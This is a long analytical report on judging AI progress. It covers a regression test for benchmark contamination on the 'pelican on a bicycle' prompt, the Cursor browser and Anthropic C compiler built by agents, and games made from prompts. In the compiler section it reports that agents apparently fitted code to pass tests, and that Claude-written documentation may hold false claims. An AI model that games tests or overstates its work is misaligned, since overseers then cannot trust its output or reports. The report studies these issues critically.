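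The simple rankings showed no sign of this. Pelicans came 6th of the 8 animals, behind cats, whales, raccoons, herons and antelopes, and all seven models drew cats, whales and raccoons better than pelicans. Bicycles came 5th of the 6 vehicles, barely ahead of planes. The planes did badly partly because some models took "plane" to mean a flat surface and stood the animal on it. A pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations.

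Even if a lab had trained its model hard on pelicans riding bicycles, those drawings could still rank below cats on skateboards, because bicycles are harder to draw. A skateboard is a board with wheels, but a bicycle's frame has to join two wheels of equal size and carry a seat, pedals and handlebars. The judge found one of these parts missing or disconnected in two thirds of the bicycle drawings.

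### Adjusting for difficulty

To separate training from difficulty, Castillo used a regression, a calculation that splits each score into parts and finds the values that fit all the drawings best. In words, the model is

judge score = the lab's general level + the difficulty of the combination + any special boost for that lab + random variation

For each lab, the regression estimates a boost for all its pelicans, another for all its bicycles, and an extra one for pelicans riding bicycles. With seven labs, that makes 21 estimates, each relative to the average lab.

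Suppose the average lab scores 4.0 across the grid but only 3.6 on a pelican riding a bicycle, a difference of 0.4 points. A stronger lab that averages 4.3 should then score about 3.9 on that combination. If the lab also draws all its pelicans 0.1 points better than expected, the prediction rises to 4.0. If it actually scores 4.9, the regression attributes the remaining 0.9 to the exact combination. Training on that one prompt should produce this kind of unexplained excess. With Willison's prompt alone, nobody could tell this lab from one that draws everything well.

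The estimates, in judge points, were:

| Boost | Drawings per lab | Range of estimates | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelicans on any vehicle | 18 | −0.11 to +0.14 | every p-value at least 0.25 |
| Any animal on a bicycle | 24 | −0.18 (Grok 4.5) to +0.27 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | p = 0.022 for Gemini; none of the others below 0.05 |
| A pelican on a bicycle | 3 | highest +0.35 (GLM-5.2) | p = 0.12 for GLM-5.2; none below 0.05 |

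A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real boost. Researchers commonly treat values below 0.05 as significant, but 21 tests should produce about one false alarm by chance. Castillo found one significant result, for Gemini's bicycles, and it does not meet the stricter threshold of about 0.002 that accounts for the number of tests. No lab had a significant boost on the pelican riding a bicycle.

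Two other observations also suggest that GLM-5.2 had a real boost on this prompt. Castillo thought its first pelican on a bicycle looked slightly better than its other drawings. In the same month, *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2's pelican was clearly better than those of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, which Willison considered stronger models. But GLM-5.2's estimate was the highest of seven labs', and if none of them had any real boost, the highest estimate would still look at least this strong in about a third of experiments.

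Castillo also looked for signs that models had memorised one particular picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles face right, and no other combination is unanimous. A general tendency to draw animals facing right, together with chance, could explain this. Of all animals on bicycles, 81% face right, as do 78% of pelicans on any vehicle and 19 of the 21 herons on bicycles. If a combination faces right 90% of the time, all 21 drawings will agree in about one experiment in nine, and the grid has 48 combinations where this could happen. Recurring props were also weak evidence of memorisation, because they appeared in combinations that nobody has accused the labs of training for. Every flamingo on a boat came with a sun, and 38% of the otters on planes wore scarves.

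### What the grid can miss

The experiment would have detected crude training on one prompt by a lab, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Castillo puts the uncertainty at about 0.6 judge points either way on average. The reported p-values imply much narrower intervals for bicycles, about 0.23 either way for Gemini, so the widest intervals are probably those for the exact combination, where each lab has only three drawings. With an interval of 0.6 either way, the test would detect a true boost of 0.6 points only about half the time, and a boost of nearly 0.9 points 80% of the time. Nine times as many drawings would narrow the interval to about 0.2 either way and cost roughly $720, compared with about $80 for the original experiment.

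The scores also depend on a single judge, GPT-5.6 Luna. Castillo didn't check whether it gives the same picture the same score twice, and made little attempt to compare its ratings with human ones. The judge comes from OpenAI, one of the labs being tested. A bias toward OpenAI's style would be a smaller problem than insensitivity to quality, because it would raise the scores of all 48 of OpenAI's combinations, and the regression compares each lab's pelicans on bicycles with that lab's other drawings. An insensitive judge could give similar scores to an ordinary pelican and an excellent one, which would hide a real boost.

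The regression also can't detect a benefit shared equally by all labs, because it measures each boost relative to the average lab. If all seven labs had trained on the prompt and benefited equally, the regression would underestimate how hard it is to draw a pelican on a bicycle. The combination's low rank of 42nd makes a large shared benefit less likely, but nobody knows where it would have ranked without such training.

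### If the training carries over

Willison's argument and Castillo's grid both assume that training on a famous prompt improves a model's drawings for that prompt more than for similar ones. OtherShrezzing, a commenter on Hacker News, suspects that labs can buy a private collection of well-drawn animals riding vehicles. Nobody has shown that such a collection exists, but a model trained on one would also draw a good flamingo on a unicycle, so comparing the two prompts would not reveal the training.

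Training aimed at one prompt is hard to detect even if only part of the benefit carries over to others. Suppose training raises a lab's scores for pelicans on bicycles by a full point and for every other combination by half a point. The regression can detect only the half-point difference, and at the average uncertainty it would miss a difference that small more often than not. If the whole benefit carries over, the regression can't distinguish the lab from one that is good at drawing. Castillo acknowledges this and calls it "SVGmaxxing", or optimising for SVG drawing as a whole.

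Google is the lab most likely to have optimised for this kind of prompt, and it has been fairly open about it. Dean's video showed the pelican along with a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe driving a tiny car, an ostrich on roller skates and a turtle on a skateboard. Willison connected the video to the earlier promise to test many kinds of creatures on many kinds of vehicles, since Google had in effect done that testing itself. Willison has since suggested that Gemini may be optimised for any animal on a vehicle, and says Google is the only lab whose staff are known to have invested specifically in SVG.

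Whether this counts as cheating depends on how widely the improvement generalizes. A model that has learned to place limbs, overlap shapes and keep parts attached will also draw better posters and diagrams, which users will notice, but one that has learned only to put animals on vehicles will disappoint anyone who wants something else. The grid can't distinguish between the two because Castillo's whale, though very different from a pelican, is still an animal on a vehicle.

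Prompts further from the original would help. Tom Gally's *Pelican-bicycle alternatives* (2026) uses 30 of them, including an octopus operating a pipe organ, a hedgehog playing an accordion and coral cleaning a ship's wheel, and shows the drawings as the models returned them. Another site, *FROGS_* (2026), prompts every model to draw a frog with a Habsburg jaw, the old royal family's jutting chin. It still relies on one prompt, but it gives each model three attempts a month and shows them all, which came to 42 drawings from 14 models in August 2026. To measure carry-over, someone would have to score drawings for prompts increasingly different from the pelican and see how quickly each lab's advantage fades.

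### Pelicans and broader ability

The evidence that pelican quality once tracked general ability is mostly Willison's own impression, informed by using the models for other work as well. But models improved at almost everything between October 2024 and late 2025, so nearly any skill would have appeared to track general ability over that period. A better test would compare models released at about the same time. *SVGenius* (2025), a benchmark with 2,377 questions on understanding, editing and generating SVG code, offers some support for the link. Among the 22 models it tested, the proprietary ones did better than the open-source ones, as one would expect if drawing followed general ability, though it also found that training models to reason helped more than making them larger.

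Since then, pelican quality has been a poor guide to general ability when comparing models of the same age. In November 2025, Willison thought Gemini 3 drew the best pelican of the leading models, while most practitioners preferred Claude Opus 4.5 for coding. That same month, coding agents became reliable enough for daily work, even though the models behind the best of them still couldn't draw a bicycle. The following April, the laptop-sized Qwen model drew better pelicans than Opus 4.7, but Willison strongly doubted that it was more useful. In November 2026, Meta's small Muse Ember drew pelicans about as well as Muse Wonder, which costs 40 times as much. By July, Willison considered the link to general ability "mostly severed" and was telling readers not to compare models this way.

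Willison still finds the test useful for comparing models from the same company. In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, 2026), every drawing by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was better than the best one from GPT-5.6 Sol, including an Astra drawing that cost less than 10 cents. Mistral Large 3 drew a terrible pelican and scored 9 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while its successor drew a good one and scored 38. Taste and interest in SVG probably vary less between one lab's successive models than between labs, which may be why these comparisons hold up better. They can still mislead if a lab starts training on drawings between releases.

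The prompt most directly measures whether a model can write valid SVG code and arrange about a dozen connected parts in space without seeing them. A good result is also some evidence of visual taste, but almost none of how the model would perform as a coding agent, because it gets no tools and no chance to revise. Willison calls this the test's biggest limitation. In November 2026, Willison used Gemini 4 Neon to make a poster about kākāpō, a rare New Zealand parrot. The software didn't show the model its own drawing, so Willison had to send it screenshots of text that had spilled out of its box. A coding agent that can open its drawing in a browser could find and fix such mistakes itself, but a single request for a pelican doesn't test whether it would.

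## Two showcase projects of early 2026: Cursor's browser and Anthropic's C compiler

Early in 2026, two companies published projects in which coding agents worked for a week or more and could test what they had made, unlike the models that drew pelicans. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, had a large group of agents write a web browser. Anthropic had a smaller team of agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. Both companies released the code, so outsiders could inspect it directly.

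### Planners, workers and a judge

Wilson Lin, the Cursor engineer behind the FastRender browser, reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026 that hundreds of agents had worked on it for close to a week and written over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Most of the post is about how the agents coordinated.

Two early ways of coordinating the agents failed. In the first, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, locking it so that no two took the same task. Agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if another agent had altered the file since it was read. This was more robust, but with no agent in charge, they made small, safe changes and avoided hard problems.

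The arrangement that worked divides the agents into planners, workers and a judge. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and they can start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker completes one task and submits the changes without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, the judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh, which helps keep agents from drifting off course.

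Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced on X that the browser "kind of works". The post drew over 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Bill Chen of OpenAI, whose GPT-5.2 model powered the agents, told Goldman that completing a long task autonomously and coherently is a very good indicator of how intelligent and general a system is. Inferring general competence from one project is a large step, and it assumes that the agents completed the project.

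### The failing builds

Two days after Lin's post, the programmer embedding-shapes (2026) tried to build the browser from the published code and reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the attempt ended with 34 errors. The project's automatic checks were also failing, and none of the last 100 commits (saved changes to the code) compiled cleanly. Cursor had given no build instructions and identified no working version, so nobody could reproduce what its video showed. embedding-shapes suggested that anything claimed to be a browser should at least compile and display a trivial page, but granted that Cursor had never explicitly claimed this one worked.

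Lin told Willison (2026), in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that requiring every commit to compile would have made the agents wait for one another, so Cursor tolerated small errors, which agents usually fixed within a few commits. Lin's July 2026 follow-up, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, put the swarm's peak at roughly 1,000 commits an hour. At that pace, 100 commits cover six minutes, so the check could not establish that the browser had never compiled. In a Hacker News discussion that embedding-shape started, another user pointed to someone who had got it to compile. Still, Cursor's announcement did not mention that if new errors arrive as fast as agents fix the old ones, someone has to stop and repair a version before anyone can use it.

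### What "from scratch" meant

Truell had said that the rendering engine, which turns a page's code into a picture, was written from scratch and had its own software for running JavaScript. The Hacker News user nindalf checked the list of outside libraries and concluded that FastRender was just Servo, an existing browser engine, with extra steps. The list included html5ever and cssparser, which Servo uses to read web pages and their styles, and rquickjs, which connects to an existing JavaScript engine.

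Lin told Willison that the agents had chosen almost all the libraries, and that the instructions had never specified how much code they should write themselves. One agent apparently added the outside JavaScript engine rather than wait for other agents to finish the project's own. Agents also copied in and modified Taffy, a library that calculates two common kinds of page layout, and Lin conceded that they should perhaps have written such parts themselves. The brief therefore didn't define or enforce the goal of building "from scratch". But the browser was more than a wrapper around Servo, and Willison found evidence of this in its mistakes.

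### What the browser could do

By 19 January, Cursor had added build instructions. Willison followed them on a Mac and got a working browser (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Google's home page looked mostly correct apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus icon near one of them. Willison's own blog was legible, but a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. An existing rendering engine would not have made such obvious errors. Willison was very surprised that agents had produced something this capable so soon.

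In the interview, Lin opened pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, which were usable but slow. JavaScript didn't run because an agent had switched it off while others worked on the engine. Lin said that about 2,000 agents had run at once at the peak, and that people could stop a run but not steer it once it began. This is good evidence that the agents worked autonomously during the run. But Lin had started FastRender as a personal project the previous November, and some of its code dated from then, so the week-long run probably began with existing code.

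FastRender therefore supports the claim that, at least once, agents extended and ran a huge codebase without supervision and produced a program that displays real pages legibly. The agents used existing libraries, and Cursor had to make the result usable by others. Lin said Cursor built the browser to study how large numbers of agents work together and never intended it to be a usable product. In the July follow-up, Lin wrote that the browser succeeded as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software".

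### One person, one agent, three days

embedding-shapes then set out to build a browser with much less. The rules, as given by embedding-shape, in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC*, were to spend three days in total, use no outside Rust libraries, run on Linux, Windows and macOS, and display some websites. (Rust is the programming language of both browsers.) Libraries that come with the operating system were allowed. The result was about 20,000 lines long, of which about 6,000 only adapt it to Windows and macOS. embedding-shape used a single Codex agent with GPT-5.2, the model that powered Cursor's agents.

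In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) tried this browser on the same blog. Everything was in the right place, and only one image was missing. Willison had assumed that a browser would require many coordinated agents and millions of lines of code, but now thought that one agent and a talented engineer could build a solid basic renderer.

This comparison is more informative than FastRender's line count alone. Willison put FastRender at about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many as the small browser, yet the small browser displayed the blog at least as well. Most of FastRender's code was therefore unnecessary for displaying pages at that level. The count is also uncertain. Lin reported over 1 million lines and Truell over 3 million, while another Cursor employee, quoted by R&D World, said 1.3 million.

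More code can also be a sign of worse work. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, the former Mozilla engineer Oliver Medhurst called FastRender "incredibly bloated", since the browser engines Ladybird and Servo do much more with about a million lines each. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) estimated that human programmers would need about 110 person-years to write as much code. But the estimate is based on the amount of code, so needless code makes the achievement look larger. At the same rate, the small browser would take about nine months. The firm, which sells code analysis, also rated FastRender's maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5% of systems it sees, and expects changes to take about four times as long as in a well-built system.

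The comparison doesn't settle whether swarms are better than single agents. An engineer guided the agent that built the small browser throughout, whereas nobody could steer Cursor's runs. FastRender also attempted more, including a JavaScript engine, while the small browser handles only HTML and CSS. Willison judged both by eye on a few pages, and each project is a single case. He wrote on Hacker News that he was still waiting for a compelling example of a swarm. FastRender had seemed to him like the first, until one person with one agent did something similar.

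### A C compiler for $20,000

Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini chose a task whose results are much easier to check. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and it cost just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library. They generated 140 million tokens to produce 100,000 lines of code, or about 1,400 tokens per line of the final program.

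The harness simply ran each agent in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended, and agents claimed tasks by writing lock files. This resembles the arrangement that failed at Cursor, but Carlini had fewer agents and, at first, hundreds of separate failing tests, so each agent could pick a different one. Carlini wrote the tests and improved them as the agents made mistakes. Late in the project, new features began to break old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes.

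The approach stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Compiling it is one enormous task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini used GCC, the standard free C compiler, as a reference. A new test compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again to narrow down which ones were faulty. Agents could then look for different bugs in different files.

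The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites, including GCC's own "torture" tests, and built a version of Linux that could start on three types of processor. It also compiled the game Doom and large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. Carlini said the project was meant to find out what models can just barely achieve, and Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating the purpose of long runs in this way. He had given the same project to earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Repeating one project across models is better evidence of progress than a new showcase for each model would be, though Carlini doesn't say how many attempts each model had.

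Carlini also disclosed the compiler's limits in some detail:

- It relied on GCC for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors (the usual kind in PCs), because its own code for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video.
- With every optimisation switched on, it produced less efficient code than GCC with every optimisation switched off.
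- Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs often broke something else.

The project's online documentation, *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, later described a compiler that used its built-in assembler and linker by default and could build over 150 additional projects. But Claude wrote all of this documentation except one paragraph, in which a human warns that nobody has validated the code, that the documentation may contain false claims, and that people should not use the compiler.

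### What users and experts found

Within hours of the release, a user complained that the compiler couldn't build the "Hello world" example in its instructions. On fresh installations of two common versions of Linux, it looked in the wrong places for two standard files. The complaint drew 288 thumbs-up reactions. The complaint was a fair criticism of the release, but the fault had little to do with whether the compiler could translate C.

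*CCC vs GCC* (2026) independently tested Anthropic's larger claims. The compiler processed all 2,844 C files in the tester's Linux kernel without an error, but linking them into a kernel failed with 40,784 errors. Carlini had reported a kernel that booted, so the difference may come from the kernel's settings or the compiler version. The tester also built SQLite, a widely used database, with both compilers. The copy built with Anthropic's compiler answered every query correctly, but took 2 hours and 6 minutes to run a benchmark that the GCC build finished in 10.3 seconds.

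That 737-fold slowdown comes almost entirely from one query, which took 7,432 seconds instead of 0.047. Without it, the slowdown would be roughly tenfold. Claude's version probably took far more steps to reach the same answer, a fault that a test checking only the answers would miss. The tester blamed small delays compounding over a billion steps, but if each step took ten times as long, the whole query would also take only ten times as long. GCC's version could not have carried out a billion steps in 0.047 seconds either.

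Other tests also gave mixed results. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) found that small programs for features such as floating-point arithmetic produced the same output with both compilers, although Claude's generated clumsier code. *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found that Claude's compiler handled many rarely used corners of C but often failed to reject invalid programs, such as ones that do arithmetic on a whole data record. The analysis attributes these failures to training on code that already compiles, which contains none of the errors a compiler should catch.

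Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, read the compiler's source code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) called the compiler a competent textbook implementation with nothing novel. Lattner thought the agents made some design choices to pass tests instead of solving the general problem, and expected the compiler to generalise poorly beyond its test suite. Lattner also considers the code of GCC and LLVM clearly part of Claude's training data, so the agents weren't independent of earlier compilers even though they had no internet access.

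John Regehr, whose research group makes tools that generate random C programs to expose compiler bugs, tested that expectation more rigorously. In earlier tests, Claude's compiler had silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 programs from one tool, Csmith, and 5 of 101 from another, YARPGen. Regehr (2026) reduced each new failing program to a few lines and gave it to Codex to fix. After 11 fixes, overnight runs of about 200,000 programs from each tool found no more wrong code. This implies, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 67,000 for programs like these.

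These results count against the strongest version of Lattner's worry. As Regehr points out, the agents could have fitted the compiler so closely to its original tests that a few repairs could not have made it work on a wider range of programs. But the random programs cover only part of C, and another company's agent made the repairs. Regehr called the bugs basic ones that a serious compiler would not contain, and said that professionals would not consider the compiler even a useful prototype. The project supports the narrower but still impressive claim that agents with very good tests have at least once written a compiler that translates large real programs mostly correctly. It doesn't show how often another team of agents would succeed, or that the compiler is fit for use.

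### What the existing tests contributed

Carlini put most of the effort into tests and feedback, because agents working alone will solve the wrong problem if the test is wrong. The tests showed when a task was finished, divided the work into pieces, and caught new code that broke old code. GCC was even more helpful, since it could give a correct result for almost any program the agents tried.

Agents building a browser get similar help. Lin chose a browser partly because it is well specified and people can see how well it works. The agents had copies of the official web standards, the Rust compiler caught many of their errors, and in the early stages they compared screenshots of their pages with a correct picture. Willison has called the web's existing test suites "the cheat code" for building a browser. In an earlier project, he had Codex translate a Python library for reading web pages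 into JavaScript, with the library's code and a full test suite in neighbouring folders.

An agent may not use such material even when it is available. In a reply to hedgehog on Hacker News, the small browser's developer said that the standards and tests were in the agent's folder but that, judging by the logs, the agent had apparently never looked at them. An engineer who checks the pages and corrects the agent can do some of the work of a test suite, and the model had probably learned much about web standards in training.

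Cursor's July experiment shows how far agents can get with a specification when they can't see the tests. Lin's agents had to rebuild SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, without its source code, its tests or the internet. Cursor then scored the results on a test suite it had never mentioned to the agents, made up of millions of database queries with known answers. It compared the old swarm with a redesigned one across four combinations of models. After four hours, the new swarm scored between 73% and 85%, and the old one between 11% and 77%. All four of the new swarm's databases eventually reached 100%.

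The experiment also gave a better-controlled comparison of code volume, and showed that judging by lines or commits would have favored the worse system. With Claude Fable 5 as planner and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 as worker, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines and the new one 9,908. With Grok 4.5, the old swarm made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the new swarm's pace, but ran into so many conflicting changes that Cursor had to pause it.

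This was much closer to a systematic evaluation than the browser project was, but Cursor ran it on its own product, and Lin reports only one result for each combination. SQLite's code and tests are public, so the models may have seen them in training even though Cursor withheld them during the run. The test suite checks only whether queries return the right answers, so a very slow database could still pass every test.

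Agents have much less to work with in open-ended design. An agent asked for a relaxing game about trees has no 835-page manual to follow and no existing game whose behaviour it should match. It can't swap in half the files of a correct version to find which of its own files make the game dull. Lattner sees the same difficulty in inventing new kinds of software, because "there is no test suite for an idea that does not exist".

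## Games made from a few prompts in 2026

Agents that build games have no test suite to check whether a game is fun, and until the autumn of 2026 this showed in their work. *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI* (Kobsik, 2026) described a wave of demonstrations in early August. These were 3D prototypes, some with music, and included a first-person shooter, a kart racer and a Minecraft clone, each made from a single prompt. A few days later, Willison tried to generate a game that was also worth playing.

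In *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), the agent received a four-year-old idea about a team of thieving raccoons and was told to work independently and make the game fun. It took screenshots of its work, ran automated playthroughs and fixed several bugs, including one that stopped players from reaching the next level. The game worked, but Willison found it boring and very easy to beat. The other raccoons were just decoration, and a player who had collected everything could only wait for dawn.

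Willison then gave the same prompt to Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, as described in *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)* (Willison, 2026). It made a much better game in 52 minutes, for about $23 at standard prices. The player rescues two raccoons from a museum and stacks them to steal a golden sardine. However, Codex put a giant black sphere over each raccoon's head and missed the mistake when it reviewed its screenshots. Willison had to send two short messages to get it fixed.

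By November, Willison remembered even the better game as dull after the first 90 seconds (*Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison, 2026). In a September talk, Willison had used this weakness to reassure people that humans still had a role. So Willison's change of mind in October came after publicly arguing the opposite and publishing the disappointing games.

### Willison's four games

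Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September. Within about five weeks, Willison had made or transformed four games that were enjoyable to play, while reading almost none of the code. All four run in a web browser.

The simplest is Tree Appreciator, which came from one prompt in the ordinary Claude app. Willison asked for a game about appreciating the differences between two computer-generated trees, and told the model to think hard about making it fun and beautiful. From that one prompt, the model ran for 3 hours and 7 minutes and produced a spot-the-difference game with music, achievements and a collection of completed trees. Anyone can play the game and read the transcript.

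Emberwick, a fantasy role-playing game, took much more guidance. It began as a demonstration of a village that players could walk around (Willison, 2026). Further requests added hills, tunnels and a cave with a sleeping troll before Willison asked Claude to turn it into a real game with a plot and a magic system. Several rounds of playtesting followed because the story could break, for example when a character needed for one quest had moved elsewhere for another. The final story lasts about 15 minutes, and Willison was embarrassed to be moved by its ending. Willison credits the model with the plot, characters, graphics and music, and describes the human creative input as little more than the village and the troll. That description leaves out the playtesting, without which some players could not have finished the story.

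Willison also gave the opening prompts to GPT-6 Pro and thought its game looked great but didn't play nearly as well. If Willison was comparing it with the finished Emberwick, Claude had an advantage because its game had gone through many fixes after the opening prompts.

The third game, Battle Drones, is a strategy game in the style of *Command & Conquer*, in which two robot armies gather scrap and fight over territory. Willison (2026) traces its history through 12 major versions and 321 commits, with key prompts and links to transcripts. The early versions are still online, so readers can judge the improvement. Willison released the code under an open licence, and a day later another developer, Gabriel Turpin, published a version set in steampunk France, with new models and music but largely the same gameplay.

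The fourth, Quarter Sun Cove, is a farming game about growing giant pumpkins. Willison wanted it to be more than a poor imitation of an existing game and was still working on it when the October post appeared.

Willison picked these four games because they were convincing, so they are not a random sample. The list leaves out at least one other game that Willison made with Opus 5.5 in October, a version of Pong played between two phones that communicate by sound. Its prompt also asked for a lot more fun. Willison doesn't report how many other attempts there were.

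### The model or the request

The history of Battle Drones is more complicated than a simple comparison between an old model and a new one. Willison started the game in July with Claude Fable 5, and neither of the first two versions was fun. In October, he switched to Opus 5.5 and asked it to "massively improve" the game, with better graphics, better gameplay and new units. The agent made five new maps and used OpenAI's image generator to make much better artwork, but Willison still got bored quickly.

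Willison's next major request was to make the game "a LOT more fun". Willison reports that Opus 5.5 spent 12 hours playtesting new features and rebalancing the game, and that it went from boring to deeply entertaining.

The last dull version and the first fun one therefore came from the same model. Switching to Opus 5.5 was not enough, and the improvement depended on the new request, the 12 hours of work, the better version the model started from, or some combination of these. A newer model may still have been necessary to make such good use of the request. Fable 5 had also been told to make the raccoon game fun and failed, but that was a different game, and Willison doesn't report giving Fable 5 the request that transformed Battle Drones. Running both models several times on the July version with that request would show how much of the improvement came from the model.

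The change also shows how an operator can affect the result without writing code or designing rules. Willison noticed that the game looked good but was still boring, decided it was worth another try and told the agent what was wrong. Someone who stopped at the third version would have concluded that Opus 5.5 couldn't make a fun strategy game.

### A birthday present in two versions

Toumbourou (2026), in *Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game*, describes two attempts at the same idea. Around January 2026, Toumbourou's young nephew asked for a beat-'em-up (a game in which heroes fight through crowds of enemies) for his birthday. He had already drawn twelve villains and five heroes based on the family, and outlined a story. Toumbourou finished a first version in June, mostly using Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, along with a ready-made template for side-scrolling games. A screenshot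 shows one hero fighting two skeletons on a plain green field. Toumbourou thought the game wasn't worth playing for more than a couple of minutes.

In November, Toumbourou got early access to Claude Fable 5.2 and left it working on the game overnight. In the prompt, which the post gives in full, Toumbourou directed the agent to the drawings and the existing game, named *Streets of Rage* and the *Ninja Turtles* arcade games as models, and asked for up to four players. The prompt also gave the agent access to OpenAI's image generator and ElevenLabs' sound effect generator.

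By morning, the agent had thrown away most of the old code and produced about 175 images and 140 audio clips. Toumbourou read its reasoning traces and found that it had written a bot to play all twelve stages in a browser, then checked screenshots for problems. The agent had also added cutscenes and an ending without being asked. Toumbourou found the game a lot of fun, and the nephew said it was exactly as he had imagined.

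The family then asked for more changes. One hero now turns into the Hulk, another has a stronger weapon, and Claude used photographs to add several more relatives as playable characters. The version readers can play online probably includes these additions, but "one-shotted" in the title refers to the version made overnight.

This is better evidence of progress than most demonstrations. Toumbourou's nephew chose the idea about ten months before Fable 5.2 came out, so nobody picked it to suit the model. The same person operated the agents both times, working from the same drawings for the same child. Toumbourou also described the June failure, so readers can compare the success with it.

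Still, several things changed besides the model:

- The November agent had an existing game to learn from, even though it replaced most of the code, and some of the villains were already done.
- The nephew had told Toumbourou what was missing from the first version.
- The November prompt was long and ambitious, and Toumbourou doesn't give the June prompts for comparison.
- The image and sound tools may have been better in November, or new to the project.

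Luck could also have played a part. If each version was a single attempt with the same chance p of producing a good game, a failure followed by a success would have probability p(1 − p), which can be as high as 25%. Luck is a less likely explanation here because the improvement was so large and the June version probably took more than one session. Toumbourou could test the other explanations by giving the November prompt, tools and starting files to Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

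Toumbourou's nephew was the right judge of whether the game matched what he had asked for, but his delight is weak evidence that strangers would enjoy it, because he and his family are its heroes. His design also deserves some of the credit. Toumbourou thought the best part was beating bosses to rescue the puppy and the parents, and the boy had planned the rescue and the unlockable parents before any agent was involved.

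### What is still unknown

The five games show that agents can now turn plain-English requests into games that at least some people enjoy, with little or no human review of the code. Readers can check this by playing the games instead of relying on videos. A systematic evaluation run in the summer might have concluded that agents couldn't make fun games, and these games would have been early evidence that this had changed.

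These examples don't show how often this approach works. Willison and Toumbourou both used Claude models, enjoy games and know how to direct agents, and each judged games they had helped make. At an October conference, Willison met several people with similar experiences, but people whose games had failed may have been less likely to mention them.

The range of genres that agents can handle is also uncertain. The games include a puzzle, a role-playing game, a strategy game, a farming game and a beat-'em-up, a fair variety for so few cases. But these are all familiar genres, and two of the prompts named existing games or series to imitate. Willison now considers making a game that plays well "shockingly easy" and thinks finding new and delightful ideas is harder.

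A report on a whole batch of games gives a better idea of the success rate. In *Vibe Coded Games Experiments*, Sweigart (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 in July to make many simple games in various programming languages. Some worked decently, others were rough and some failed altogether. The successes included versions of Tetris, Asteroids and Snake, but Sweigart wouldn't have paid 99 cents for any of the games. Sweigart used an older model and mostly copied classics, so we can't infer a success rate for Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2 from these results.

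### The 945 entries to Vibe Jam

A contest can show many more attempts, because its organizers also count the entries that didn't win. Pieter Levels, a programmer who posts as levelsio, runs Vibe Jam, an annual contest for games written mostly by AI. The 2026 contest ran from 1 April to 1 May and received 945 entries, according to Colyseus' *Vibe Jam 2026* (2026).

*Cursor Vibe Jam 2026* (levelsio, 2026) required new games that were free to play in a browser, with AI writing at least 90% of the code. Each person could enter only one game. A jury was to judge the games in May, but the rules list no scoring criteria. There were three main prizes and twelve special ones, with popularity prizes based on a tracking script that every game had to include. If fifteen different games won, they would make up about 1.6% of the entries.

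The 945 entries undercount the attempts, because they leave out people who gave up, and anyone who made several games could enter only the best. The count also doesn't show how many prompts each game took. The 90% rule applies only to code, so it doesn't limit how much a person steered the agent.

Public attention concentrated on far fewer games. Summer Engine's *Cursor Vibe Jam 2026* reports more than 242,000 players, an average of about 256 per game. Colyseus, which sells software for multiplayer games, listed the 48 entries that used its product, along with the likes on each developer's most popular recent video. Among the 37 developers with a recent video, the top video had 797 likes, about 43% of the total, and the median had 12. Likes depend on the video's appeal and the size of the developer's following as well as the game's quality.

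Colyseus also considered the entries much more polished than those of 2025, which numbered more than 1,000 according to Vibe Jam's *2025 Vibe Coding Game Jam* (2025). A fairer comparison would have reviewers play 100 randomly chosen games from each year without knowing which year they came from. If the games still worked, this would estimate the share of enjoyable games in each year to within about 10 percentage points. It would measure what people could make with AI and chose to submit. The results would already be out of date for the best agents, since the 2026 contest closed almost five months before Opus 5.5 came out.

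## Open-world evaluations: single long runs reported in full

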